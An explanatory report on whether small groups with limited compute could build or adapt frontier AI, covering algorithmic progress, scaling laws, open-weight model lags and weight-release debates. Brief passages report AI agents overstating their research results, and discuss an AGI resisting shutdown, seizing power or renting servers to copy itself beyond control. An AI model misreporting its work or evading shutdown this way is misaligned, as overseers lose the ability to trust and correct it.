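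Barnett used the same data to ask what would happen if governments capped researchers' compute. A cap at eight H100s, or at the total compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Even this probably overstates the effect, because researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments, stop bad ones sooner and look for different kinds of ideas. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though they may have more effect as compute requirements grow.

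A small group could plausibly discover one important method, but building a leading model takes dozens, and someone has to check that they work together at full scale. A group can read about the published methods for free, which saves it most of the research, but it still has to do the entire final training run.

### Can AI agents replace the missing staff?

A group that cannot hire researchers might rent AI agents instead. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested how well this works by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, which many small groups could afford. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without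 fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are little evidence of whether they could have invented it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind that work rejected both results. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

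Agents have done far better at rewriting large programs. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer, supervising Claude, moved about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and the AI bill was about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

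An agent rewriting an existing program can use the old version to see what the new one has to do and to check its work thousands of times. A researcher has no such reference when deciding which question is worth asking or whether a surprising result means anything. Agents can therefore already do much of the engineering that a small group lacks the staff for. They cannot yet replace the people who choose what to build, so a group with one very good researcher would gain the most from them.

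AI seems to be speeding up research considerably at Anthropic, a leading AI company. A small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

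The size of the effect is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Still, in its prospectus, which Rijo quotes, Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also getting harder. The poor results in Epoch AI's October test may therefore not hold for long.

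Anthropic's agents work alongside thousands of staff and billions of dollars' worth of chips, and a small group's would not. Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to think about how much this matters. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ the rate at which it improves, and $C$ the capability of AI systems. An elasticity $\varepsilon_{X,Y}$ is the percentage change in $X$ that follows from a 1 percent change in $Y$. With people and compute held fixed, progress speeds up by itself if

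$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first term covers how past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The second is the loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They roughly calculate that the condition holds if each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent, though it has been rising.

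If the total did pass 1, a group could in principle keep accelerating on the hardware it already had, and the compute barrier would matter much less. But the elasticities may differ between groups. Agents that propose a hundred promising ideas a day are of limited use to a group with enough compute to test only one. Cunningham and colleagues say compute for experiments could be a bottleneck even for the large companies, and a group with eight H100s would reach it much sooner.

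## How fast does the cost of a given capability fall, and for whom?

The compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year because researchers keep finding better methods, a trend called algorithmic progress. If it continued for long enough, a small group could eventually match one of today's leading models without buying another chip. How long that would take depends on the rate of progress, which is very uncertain, and on whether better methods help small-scale developers as much as large companies.

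### Measuring algorithmic progress

If an old method needs $C$ FLOP to reach a certain score and a new method needs $C/f$, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is $f$. A developer's effective compute is its actual compute multiplied by the gains since some reference date. For example, if methods have become ten times as efficient since that date, $10^{23}$ FLOP of actual compute is equivalent to $10^{24}$ FLOP of effective compute.

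In *The Closing Window*, Barnett puts the yearly efficiency gain at between 3 and 60 times. Most published figures are near the bottom of that range. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues of 3 times a year for pretraining, and two estimates, of 3.5 and 10 times, for the whole process of building a model. They also report that the compute needed to reach GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3 times based on the prices of open models.

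These figures differ partly because they measure different things. An estimate for pretraining leaves out the gains from post-training. Estimates that include those gains depend on knowing how much compute recent models took, which companies have mostly stopped publishing.

Some studies also count better data as algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, the newer data increased efficiency 12-fold and the newer recipes increased it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

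Differences in the yearly rate of progress compound quickly. Over five years, progress of 3 times a year cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of 243, and 10 times a year cuts it by a factor of 100,000. At 60 times a year the factor would be almost 800 million, and a single H100 could do the equivalent of a $10^{26}$ FLOP training run in about two minutes. Progress seems very unlikely to continue at that rate for five years, though it might for a few months.

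### Sixteen chips for a year

A group with two ordinary AI servers has sixteen H100s. Renting them for a year at $3 an hour each would cost about $420,000, which a wealthy hobbyist or a small start-up could pay. If the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed, in a year they perform

$$16 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (3.15 \times 10^{7}) \approx 2 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP},$$

where the last factor on the left is the number of seconds in a year. A training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, at the upper end for leading models in early 2025, is 500 times larger. If methods improve by a factor of $g$ each year, the gap closes after

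$$t = \frac{\ln 500}{\ln g} \text{ years}.$$

That is about 5.7 years if $g$ is 3, 2.7 years if it is 10, and 1.5 years if it is 60.

The calculation treats the target as fixed. By the time the group can match a model that took $10^{26}$ FLOP to train with the methods in use at the start, the companies will have built more capable ones. If the leading models of late 2026 took $10^{27}$ FLOP, matching those would take 7.8, 3.7 or 2.1 years. The training run adds another year, and the calculation doesn't include compute for experiments or for a run that fails halfway.

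Other assumptions make the estimate too pessimistic. One is that the group keeps the same chips throughout, although it could rent better ones for the same money as they came out. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year as the year before, the slowest of the three cases shortens from 5.7 years to 4.3.

The most doubtful assumption is that the group gets the full benefit of every new method immediately. Companies keep some methods secret, and even a published method may be less useful on sixteen chips than on a hundred thousand.

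### The argument that small budgets catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models trained on small, fixed budgets, which they call "meek" models, will approach the performance of the best ones. Their argument rests on a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Performance here means loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

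$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

The 1.7 is loss that no model can remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the rest of the loss by about 30 percent, so each increase removes less than the one before.

The paper compares two developers who each start with $1,000, enough for about $10^{20}$ FLOP. Hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and better methods make that computation 2.8 times as effective. One developer never spends more than $1,000 on a model. The other multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year, which together with better hardware gives the fivefold yearly growth in compute seen in large models between 2010 and 2022. After $t$ years, the difference in loss is

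$$\Delta L = A\left[(g_a g_h)^t C_0\right]^{-\alpha} - A\left[(g_a g_h g_i)^t C_0\right]^{-\alpha},$$

where $A$ is 1070, $\alpha$ is 0.155, $C_0$ is the initial compute, and $g_a$, $g_h$ and $g_i$ are the yearly growth factors for methods, hardware and investment.

At first the big spender pulls ahead. Later, both developers have removed most of the loss that can be removed, and extra money buys very little. The advantage is greatest at

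$$t^* = \frac{1}{\alpha \ln g_i}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(g_a g_h g_i)}{\ln(g_a g_h)}\right),$$

which comes to about 3.3 years with these figures. By then the leader is spending 70 times as much as the meek developer and is ahead by 0.20 in loss. After ten years it is spending more than 300,000 times as much, about $340 million per model, but its lead has shrunk to 0.09.

The time to the peak, $t^*$, is counted from when the small budget was enough for a leading model. For $1,000 that was around 2017, so the leader's advantage over such a budget should have peaked in about 2020. $t^*$ doesn't depend on the size of the initial budget, but it depends strongly on the exponent $\alpha$. With an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes after about ten years. The formula also can't hold indefinitely, because in year twenty the leader would be spending more than $100 trillion on one model, roughly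 the world's annual output.

The same reasoning applies more strongly to people who only want to run a model. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the price of running a model of given quality falls by a factor of at least nine each year. Under the usual rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its data, a model ten times larger takes a hundred times as much compute to train. So a user who can afford to run a model ten times larger benefits from a hundred times as much training compute, which somebody else paid for.

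The evidence from real models is mixed. On a public leaderboard, the best models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar to run per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) had nearly caught up with the best models overall. For training, Gundlach and colleagues had to use the number of parameters as a stand-in for compute, and by that measure the gap appeared to be constant or growing.

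A bigger problem is that two models with the same loss can differ a lot in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with nearly equal pretraining losses. GPT-4o scores 127 on capability and o3 scores 149, and reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is about learning to imitate a fixed body of human text, and they are unsure whether it applies to models that learn from their own attempts at problems. They also point out that a tiny difference in loss can hide a large difference in skill. For example, a model needs the rules of arithmetic to predict the arithmetic in a large collection of text, but arithmetic makes up very little of that text.

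### Which advantages shrink

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson revised the argument a year later with two colleagues. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether small developers catch up with large ones depends on how capability is measured. If a measure has a maximum, as a test score does, the gap must eventually close, because both small and large developers keep improving and neither can exceed the maximum.

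If the measure has no maximum, the gap closes only if the measure rises more slowly than $\log \log C$, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Suppose one developer's effective compute grows a thousandfold every decade and another's grows a millionfold. The first adds three zeros to its total each decade and the second adds six. If the measure rises by one point whenever the number of zeros doubles, as $\log \log C$ does, the second developer stays about one point ahead indefinitely, because it always adds twice as many zeros. If the measure instead rises by one point for every zero, the gap widens by three points a decade.

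Very few useful measures rise so slowly that multiplying compute by 10^20, from 10^20 to 10^40, adds only one point.

A chess program's win rate against people has a maximum. In 1997 it took a specially built IBM computer to beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Today a cheap phone can beat any human player. The best chess programs still improve with more compute, but the improvement makes no difference against a human opponent.

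The length of task that a model can complete has no such maximum. METR measures this as a time horizon, the time a task takes a skilled person when the model succeeds at it half the time. In a simple model of why horizons grow, a task consists of many independent steps, and the AI has a probability $\varepsilon$ of making a fatal error at each one. The number of steps it can complete with a 50 percent chance of success is then

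$$n \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\varepsilon}.$$

Halving the error rate doubles the length of the task. According to Fogelson and colleagues, halving it takes about 90 times as much training compute.

The same two developers can converge in error rate while diverging in the length of the tasks they can manage. Suppose both start with a 5 percent error rate per step, a figure invented for illustration, and errors fall with compute in the same way as the removable part of the loss. The small developer's effective compute grows threefold a year and the leader's fifteenfold. After four years, the small developer's error rate is 2.5 percent and the leader's is 0.9 percent, so they can manage tasks of about 27 and 74 steps. After twelve years, the error rates are 0.65 and 0.03 percent. The difference has shrunk from 1.6 percentage points to 0.6, but the small developer can manage about 107 steps and the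 leader more than 2,000.

Whether that matters depends on what the system is used for. Both developers can cause a catastrophe that takes a hundred steps, but the small developer is still far behind if it takes a thousand, or if it requires beating a defender who has the leader's system.

Fogelson and colleagues caution that convergence may take a long time and that the leaders may pull further ahead first. They assume that everyone benefits from better methods, but their conclusion still holds with some secrecy, as long as shared progress doesn't stop altogether. The conclusion also depends on the leaders being able to keep increasing their spending exponentially. If their revenue stopped growing fast enough to pay for that, the gap in compute itself could shrink, and small developers would do better on every measure.

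### Gains that need scale

The best evidence that small developers benefit less from algorithmic progress comes from several of the same researchers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the sources of past gains. Ho and colleagues had estimated that language-model training methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If so, replacing the methods one at a time with older ones should show which were responsible.

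The researchers began with a small modern transformer, swapped components for older versions, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, including the switch to transformers from LSTMs, which many language models used before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might bring the total gain to about 76-fold, which is less than a hundredth of 22,000.

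Gundlach and colleagues think the missing gains exist only at larger scales. They trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If the trend continues up to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which they take as the typical scale of notable models in 2023, switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed at that scale by a factor of 352.

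The second gain that depends on scale comes from better balancing a model's size against the amount of text it learns from. Developers once followed a formula that made models too large for their data. Correcting this saves little compute for a small model but more as models grow, and by 2023 it cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. With the smaller improvements included, the total gain is a factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two gains that depend on size account for 88 percent of that total.

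For a training run of only $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain from better methods may have been about 20-fold. Chips improved about 32-fold over ten years, so hardware contributed more at that scale.

These findings also explain part of the disagreement about the yearly rate. If a method's advantage grows with scale, a company that keeps increasing its compute will measure rapid progress even if nobody invents anything new. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to become 63 percent more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so that comparison shows no yearly progress.

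The exact numbers are uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model, and the factor of 352 comes from extending a line far beyond the data. A small error in the line's slope would change that factor a lot. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate of 22,000, but that estimate may have been too high. Another analysis that Gundlach and colleagues cite suggests reducing it by about a factor of ten.

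### The sixteen chips again

The group with sixteen chips already gets the full benefit of past advances. The experiments that found gains of less than a hundredfold used training runs of $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ FLOP, which one H100 can finish in less than a minute. The group has $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about fifteen times the scale at which transformers supposedly gave a 352-fold gain. It may not benefit from future advances, which might help only at $10^{26}$ FLOP or above.

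Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a method improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a run of $10^{20}$ FLOP and by 4 times in a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP. If the benefit rises steadily between the two, the sixteen-chip group would get an improvement of about 2.6 times, well short of the full gain but still useful.

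Cunningham and colleagues report yearly rates of progress that take scale into account: 1.5 times for small training runs and 2.5 times at the frontier. The group would need about 15 years to close a gap of 500 times at the lower rate, and almost seven at the higher one. Neither rate fits the group exactly, because the lower one describes much smaller runs and the higher one describes developers who kept adding compute. Part of the progress those developers made came from their extra chips, so a group with a fixed number of chips should expect somewhat less.

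| Yearly gain | What the figure describes | Years to match a $10^{26}$ FLOP model | Years to match a $10^{27}$ FLOP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Pretraining at small scale | 15.3 | 21.0 |
| 1.9 | Public data and recipes at $10^{19}$ FLOP | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| 2.5 | Pretraining at frontier scale | 6.8 | 9.3 |
| 3 | Common estimate for pretraining | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| 10 | High estimate for the whole process | 2.7 | 3.7 |
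| 60 | Top of Barnett's range | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Seven to fifteen years is therefore a reasonable range if pretraining continues to improve as it did up to 2023. But the study of past gains leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning, which have driven much of the progress since then. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If the group could reproduce that gain and the model it wanted to match lacked it, the remaining gap would shrink from 500 times to 50, and the range would fall to four to ten years. Higher running costs would later offset part of this saving.

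Scale also affects who discovers new methods. An idea that helps little at $10^{20}$ FLOP but a lot at $10^{25}$ will look unpromising to somebody who can only test it at the smaller scale, and some valuable ideas may make small models worse. A small group would have to wait for a large company to discover and publish such ideas. But a small group that searched for methods that work at its own scale might find some that large companies had no reason to look for. Efficiency already differs enormously among developers of small models.

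### A faster frontier

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which companies normally keep private. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using this measure to compare developers and set shared safety standards. Pachocki acknowledges that competitors can see more clearly from the figures where OpenAI stands.

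OpenAI tested 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, which it released in 2022, on the same sample of its own code. It had kept this code out of the training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the results. Their loss on this code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

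The scaling law in the argument about meek models instead predicts that each year's reduction in loss will get smaller as a developer removes more of the loss, even when compute grows exponentially. A sudden acceleration means something else changed, such as the amount of compute OpenAI used, the quality of its data or its methods.

A LessWrong user, gw (2026), offers a possible explanation for the seven-fold acceleration in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years, while its research continued and its supply of chips grew. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of improvements at once and then quickly train several larger models. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described the first of them as the result of two years of research. If this is right, the acceleration is mostly a delayed return to the old trend, and extending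 the steep line into 2027 would be a mistake.

Other measures don't clearly support the steep line either. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since noted that two indices of overall capability show no matching break. METR tentatively explains this by differences in how well models use a longer output. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did find an earlier acceleration, with three of its four capability measures rising two to three times as fast since reasoning models appeared. Those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may have been slower.

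Pretraining loss captures almost none of this earlier acceleration. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

Even if the recent jump at OpenAI was a one-off, Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. Whether this would help small developers depends on what causes the burst and who learns about it.

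### Fixed dangers and relative ones

Faster progress at the frontier affects small developers differently depending on whether a system becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability or only when it is more capable than other people's systems.

Suppose a system becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability that would take $10^{28}$ FLOP to reach with today's methods. This figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. A leading company now trains with $10^{27}$ FLOP and increases its compute fivefold each year, while the methods available to everyone improve threefold each year. The company reaches the dangerous level in about ten months. The sixteen-chip group, which benefits only from the better methods, takes almost ten years.

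If the company speeds up by using secret methods, it might build the first dangerous system in five months instead of ten, but the small group still needs almost ten years. The public then has slightly longer to prepare between that system and the first one built by a small group. Buying more chips would have a similar effect.

If shared methods improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, the company reaches the level in about seven months and the group in less than five years. The time for preparation falls from nine years to a little over four. So for a fixed danger, we can infer little about small developers from faster progress at the frontier alone. How quickly methods become public and work at small scale matters more.

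Fogelson and colleagues suggest that once a model can reliably help a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, further improvement may add little to the harm. Even if only the leading companies have such a model today, many others may eventually have one. Limits on chips or training compute would delay this but not prevent it unless algorithmic progress also stopped.

Other dangers depend on how far small developers trail the frontier. An attacker's success against a computer network depends on how good the defender's tools are, and an AI that could have broken into almost any network in 2024 may achieve little against networks that a much better AI has since repaired. Faster progress at the frontier could therefore protect people from small developers, provided that defenders get access to the best models and use them. It also leaves more power with the few companies that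 own those models.

The danger from AGI could depend both on what it can do and on how it compares with other systems. A system that can do most of what a skilled person does doesn't become less capable when a company builds something better. But its chances of seizing power, or of resisting an attempt to shut it down, would depend partly on the systems opposing it. If a small group builds AGI ten years after the companies do, much stronger systems may already be monitoring for it, or nobody may have set them to do so.

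## Can a small group start from a model someone else has released?

If pretraining keeps improving at its past pace, a group with sixteen H100s would need roughly seven to fifteen years to train a model as good as the leading ones of early 2025. It could download a better one today, because the best open-weight models passed that level some time ago.

The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, so a small group can download it instead of training a comparable model. Epoch AI estimates that its training took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. That much computation would take sixteen H100s almost thirty years, or cost about $12 million at $3 per chip-hour, excluding staff and failed experiments. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, Kimi K2.5 scores 148. GPT-5, which OpenAI released less than six months before Kimi K2.5, scores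 150.

A company that releases a model usually publishes the weights and the network's design, but mostly keeps the training data and its records of failed experiments. A small group that downloads the model therefore gets a working system without all the knowledge it would need to build the next one.

### Why nobody can recall a release

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how quickly a company can withdraw a closed model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers.

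If a developer finds a weakness in a model after publishing its weights, it can correct the next version, but the old one stays in circulation. The think tank CFG reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of open models with the safeguards removed. CFG adds that developers decide whether to publish using only their own judgment, with no shared standards.

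The risk of releasing a model is difficult to judge because the model can become more capable afterwards. Researchers keep finding better ways to post-train models, and anybody could apply a method from 2028 to weights from 2026. Cheaper chips will also let more people run the model. Tests before release can't fully account for either change.

### How far behind the released models are

The lag between closed and open models determines how soon a small group can have what the large companies have. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the first day that a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as a given open model on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2,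 scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, open models were only 64 days behind the frontier. The lag then grew by a day every day because nobody released a better open model. Lags measured on release day therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than they usually are.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and found an average of four months. Its test is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. Requiring the open model to have the higher score raises the average to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April, against 150.0 for GPT-5 and 153.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released in November 2025. Under the strict test, it is ahead of GPT-5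 only. Under the lenient test, it might also count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, because all these scores have wide margins of error.

The choice of benchmarks can matter even more. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured, for each one, how long after a closed model first passed a given score an open model did the same. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to see. This is most likely because developers of open models train more heavily for the public tests, deliberately or not. If so, the lag on ordinary work may be longer still. But part of the difference could come from how evaluators run private tests. To protect their questions, some use other companies to host the open models instead of the developers' own services, and those companies sometimes run the models slightly badly.

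Open models also lag more in some skills than in others. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares open and closed models on cybersecurity. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. On a long attack that it had to carry out by itself in a simulated network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. That attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI has fewer of these long tests and treats their results as weaker evidence. Still, if small differences in error rate add up over many steps, as Fogelson and colleagues argue, one would expect open models to lag more on long tasks.

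Later cyber results are similar. In October, Barry used Epoch AI's cyber index to assess GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the two models about equal on three new, better-protected networks, though neither completed the hardest network. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi's weights from November, about five months later.

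A model only a few months behind the frontier can still be much less capable. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, although AISI put it only four to seven months behind the frontier. Closed models had just improved very quickly, and two of them, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. Similarly, Raschka puts Kimi K3 at 95 days behind overall when it was released, but The Decoder reports that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint AISI and CAISI test of cyber skills.

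| Measure | Date | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the strict test |
| Public benchmarks among the 17 | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks among the 17 | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

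It isn't clear whether open models are catching up. AISI's figure for the lag on cyber tasks fell from between six and ten months in 2025. Epoch AI's figure for the general lag rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has grown since. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging every model by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular era. Once closed models are near full marks on an old test, open models will catch up on it regardless of how the two compare on other tests.

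These comparisons leave out models that companies have not released, so the companies' real lead is probably longer. But even a one-year lead would be short compared with the time a small group would need to train an equivalent model itself.

### What a group can run

Little equipment is needed to run small models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one gaming graphics card, the RTX 5090, which then cost less than $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI cautioned that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

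More recent scores on Epoch AI's index suggest that this still held in early 2026. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion parameters, in February 2026. Compressed to half a byte each, the parameters take up about 18 gigabytes, which fits in the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory. The model scores 144.9, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 (142.0) and OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 (147.3), which puts it about 10 to 12 months behind. Epoch AI tested the version that Alibaba runs on its own servers, so a compressed copy run at home might score a little lower.

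The largest open models need a small cluster to run. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 1.1 terabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes fourteen of them. The group with sixteen chips could run Ergo, with a little memory left over for the computation, and renting the chips would cost $48 an hour. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would fit them into a single server with eight H100s, but would somewhat reduce the quality of the model's output.

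The group could not run Ergo on anything like a company's scale. The model uses 55 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes about $1.1 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed could process at most about 5 billion tokens a day, and probably far fewer, because the chips would often be waiting for data from memory. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day according to Cloutier and colleagues, which is about 8,000 times the group's maximum.

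A group that doesn't need privacy can pay a hosting company to run the model instead, though the company can cut it off. AISI estimated that a test using 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for two closed Claude models.

### Improving a downloaded model

To build AGI from a released model, the group would have to make it better.

DeepSeek's R1 is an example of how much it can cost to improve an existing model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train and that the May 2025 version of R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, took $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ in total. If both estimates are right, about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP of extra training raised the score on the capabilities index from 133 to 142. This nine-point gain is slightly more than the average gap of eight points between open and closed models in early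 2026. At the usual $3 per chip-hour, the extra compute would cost about $1.5 million, which a start-up could afford but few hobbyists could. The same training would occupy the sixteen chips for three and a half years.

A group starting now couldn't expect the same gain for the same money. R1 improved so much partly because V3 had received little of this kind of training, but today's open models have already had a lot of it. The group would have to find an improvement that Moonshot or Amazon had missed.

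AI agents could help a small group look for ways to improve an open model. In an experiment described in *ImportAI 449*, agents tried to post-train open models on their own. Models trained by the best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored an average of 23.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for versions that were already instruction-tuned. A group that starts from one of those versions would have to beat 51.1 percent to add anything. But an agent running on a model about six months older had scored only 9.9 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 is itself well behind the current frontier. *ImportAI 449* predicts that within two years agents will be able to find an open model and improve it for a chosen task without help.

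The group also depends on companies continuing to release models. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), one commercial reason to do so is that giving away one product can increase demand for another that the company sells. If that reason disappeared, or governments stopped the releases, everyone would still have the last model released. It would fall further behind closed models for as long as those kept improving, except to the extent that small groups could improve it themselves.

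### The argument over publishing weights

Aguirre argues in AI Frontiers (2025) that nobody could contain a widely released AGI. It would be useful and easy to copy, so copies would spread, and before long some would have no safeguards. An AGI could send payments and rent servers to run more copies of itself. Aguirre compares it to an invasive species, such as the cane toad or kudzu, that reaches a place with plenty of resources and few defences. Unlike those species, an AGI would be at least as intelligent as the people trying to remove it.

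Aguirre also expects attackers to gain more than defenders. The United States and its allies already employ excellent physicists and virologists, and most criminals and terrorists do not, so an expert system that everyone can use would mainly help those who had no experts before.

The comparison with invasive species leaves out an obstacle. Kudzu needs only soil and sunlight, which are widely available, but each running copy of a model as large as Ergo needs hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips. The owner of those chips can turn them off. An AGI that fitted on a gaming computer could run in far more places. If small models keep matching the best large models about a year later, this obstacle might not last long.

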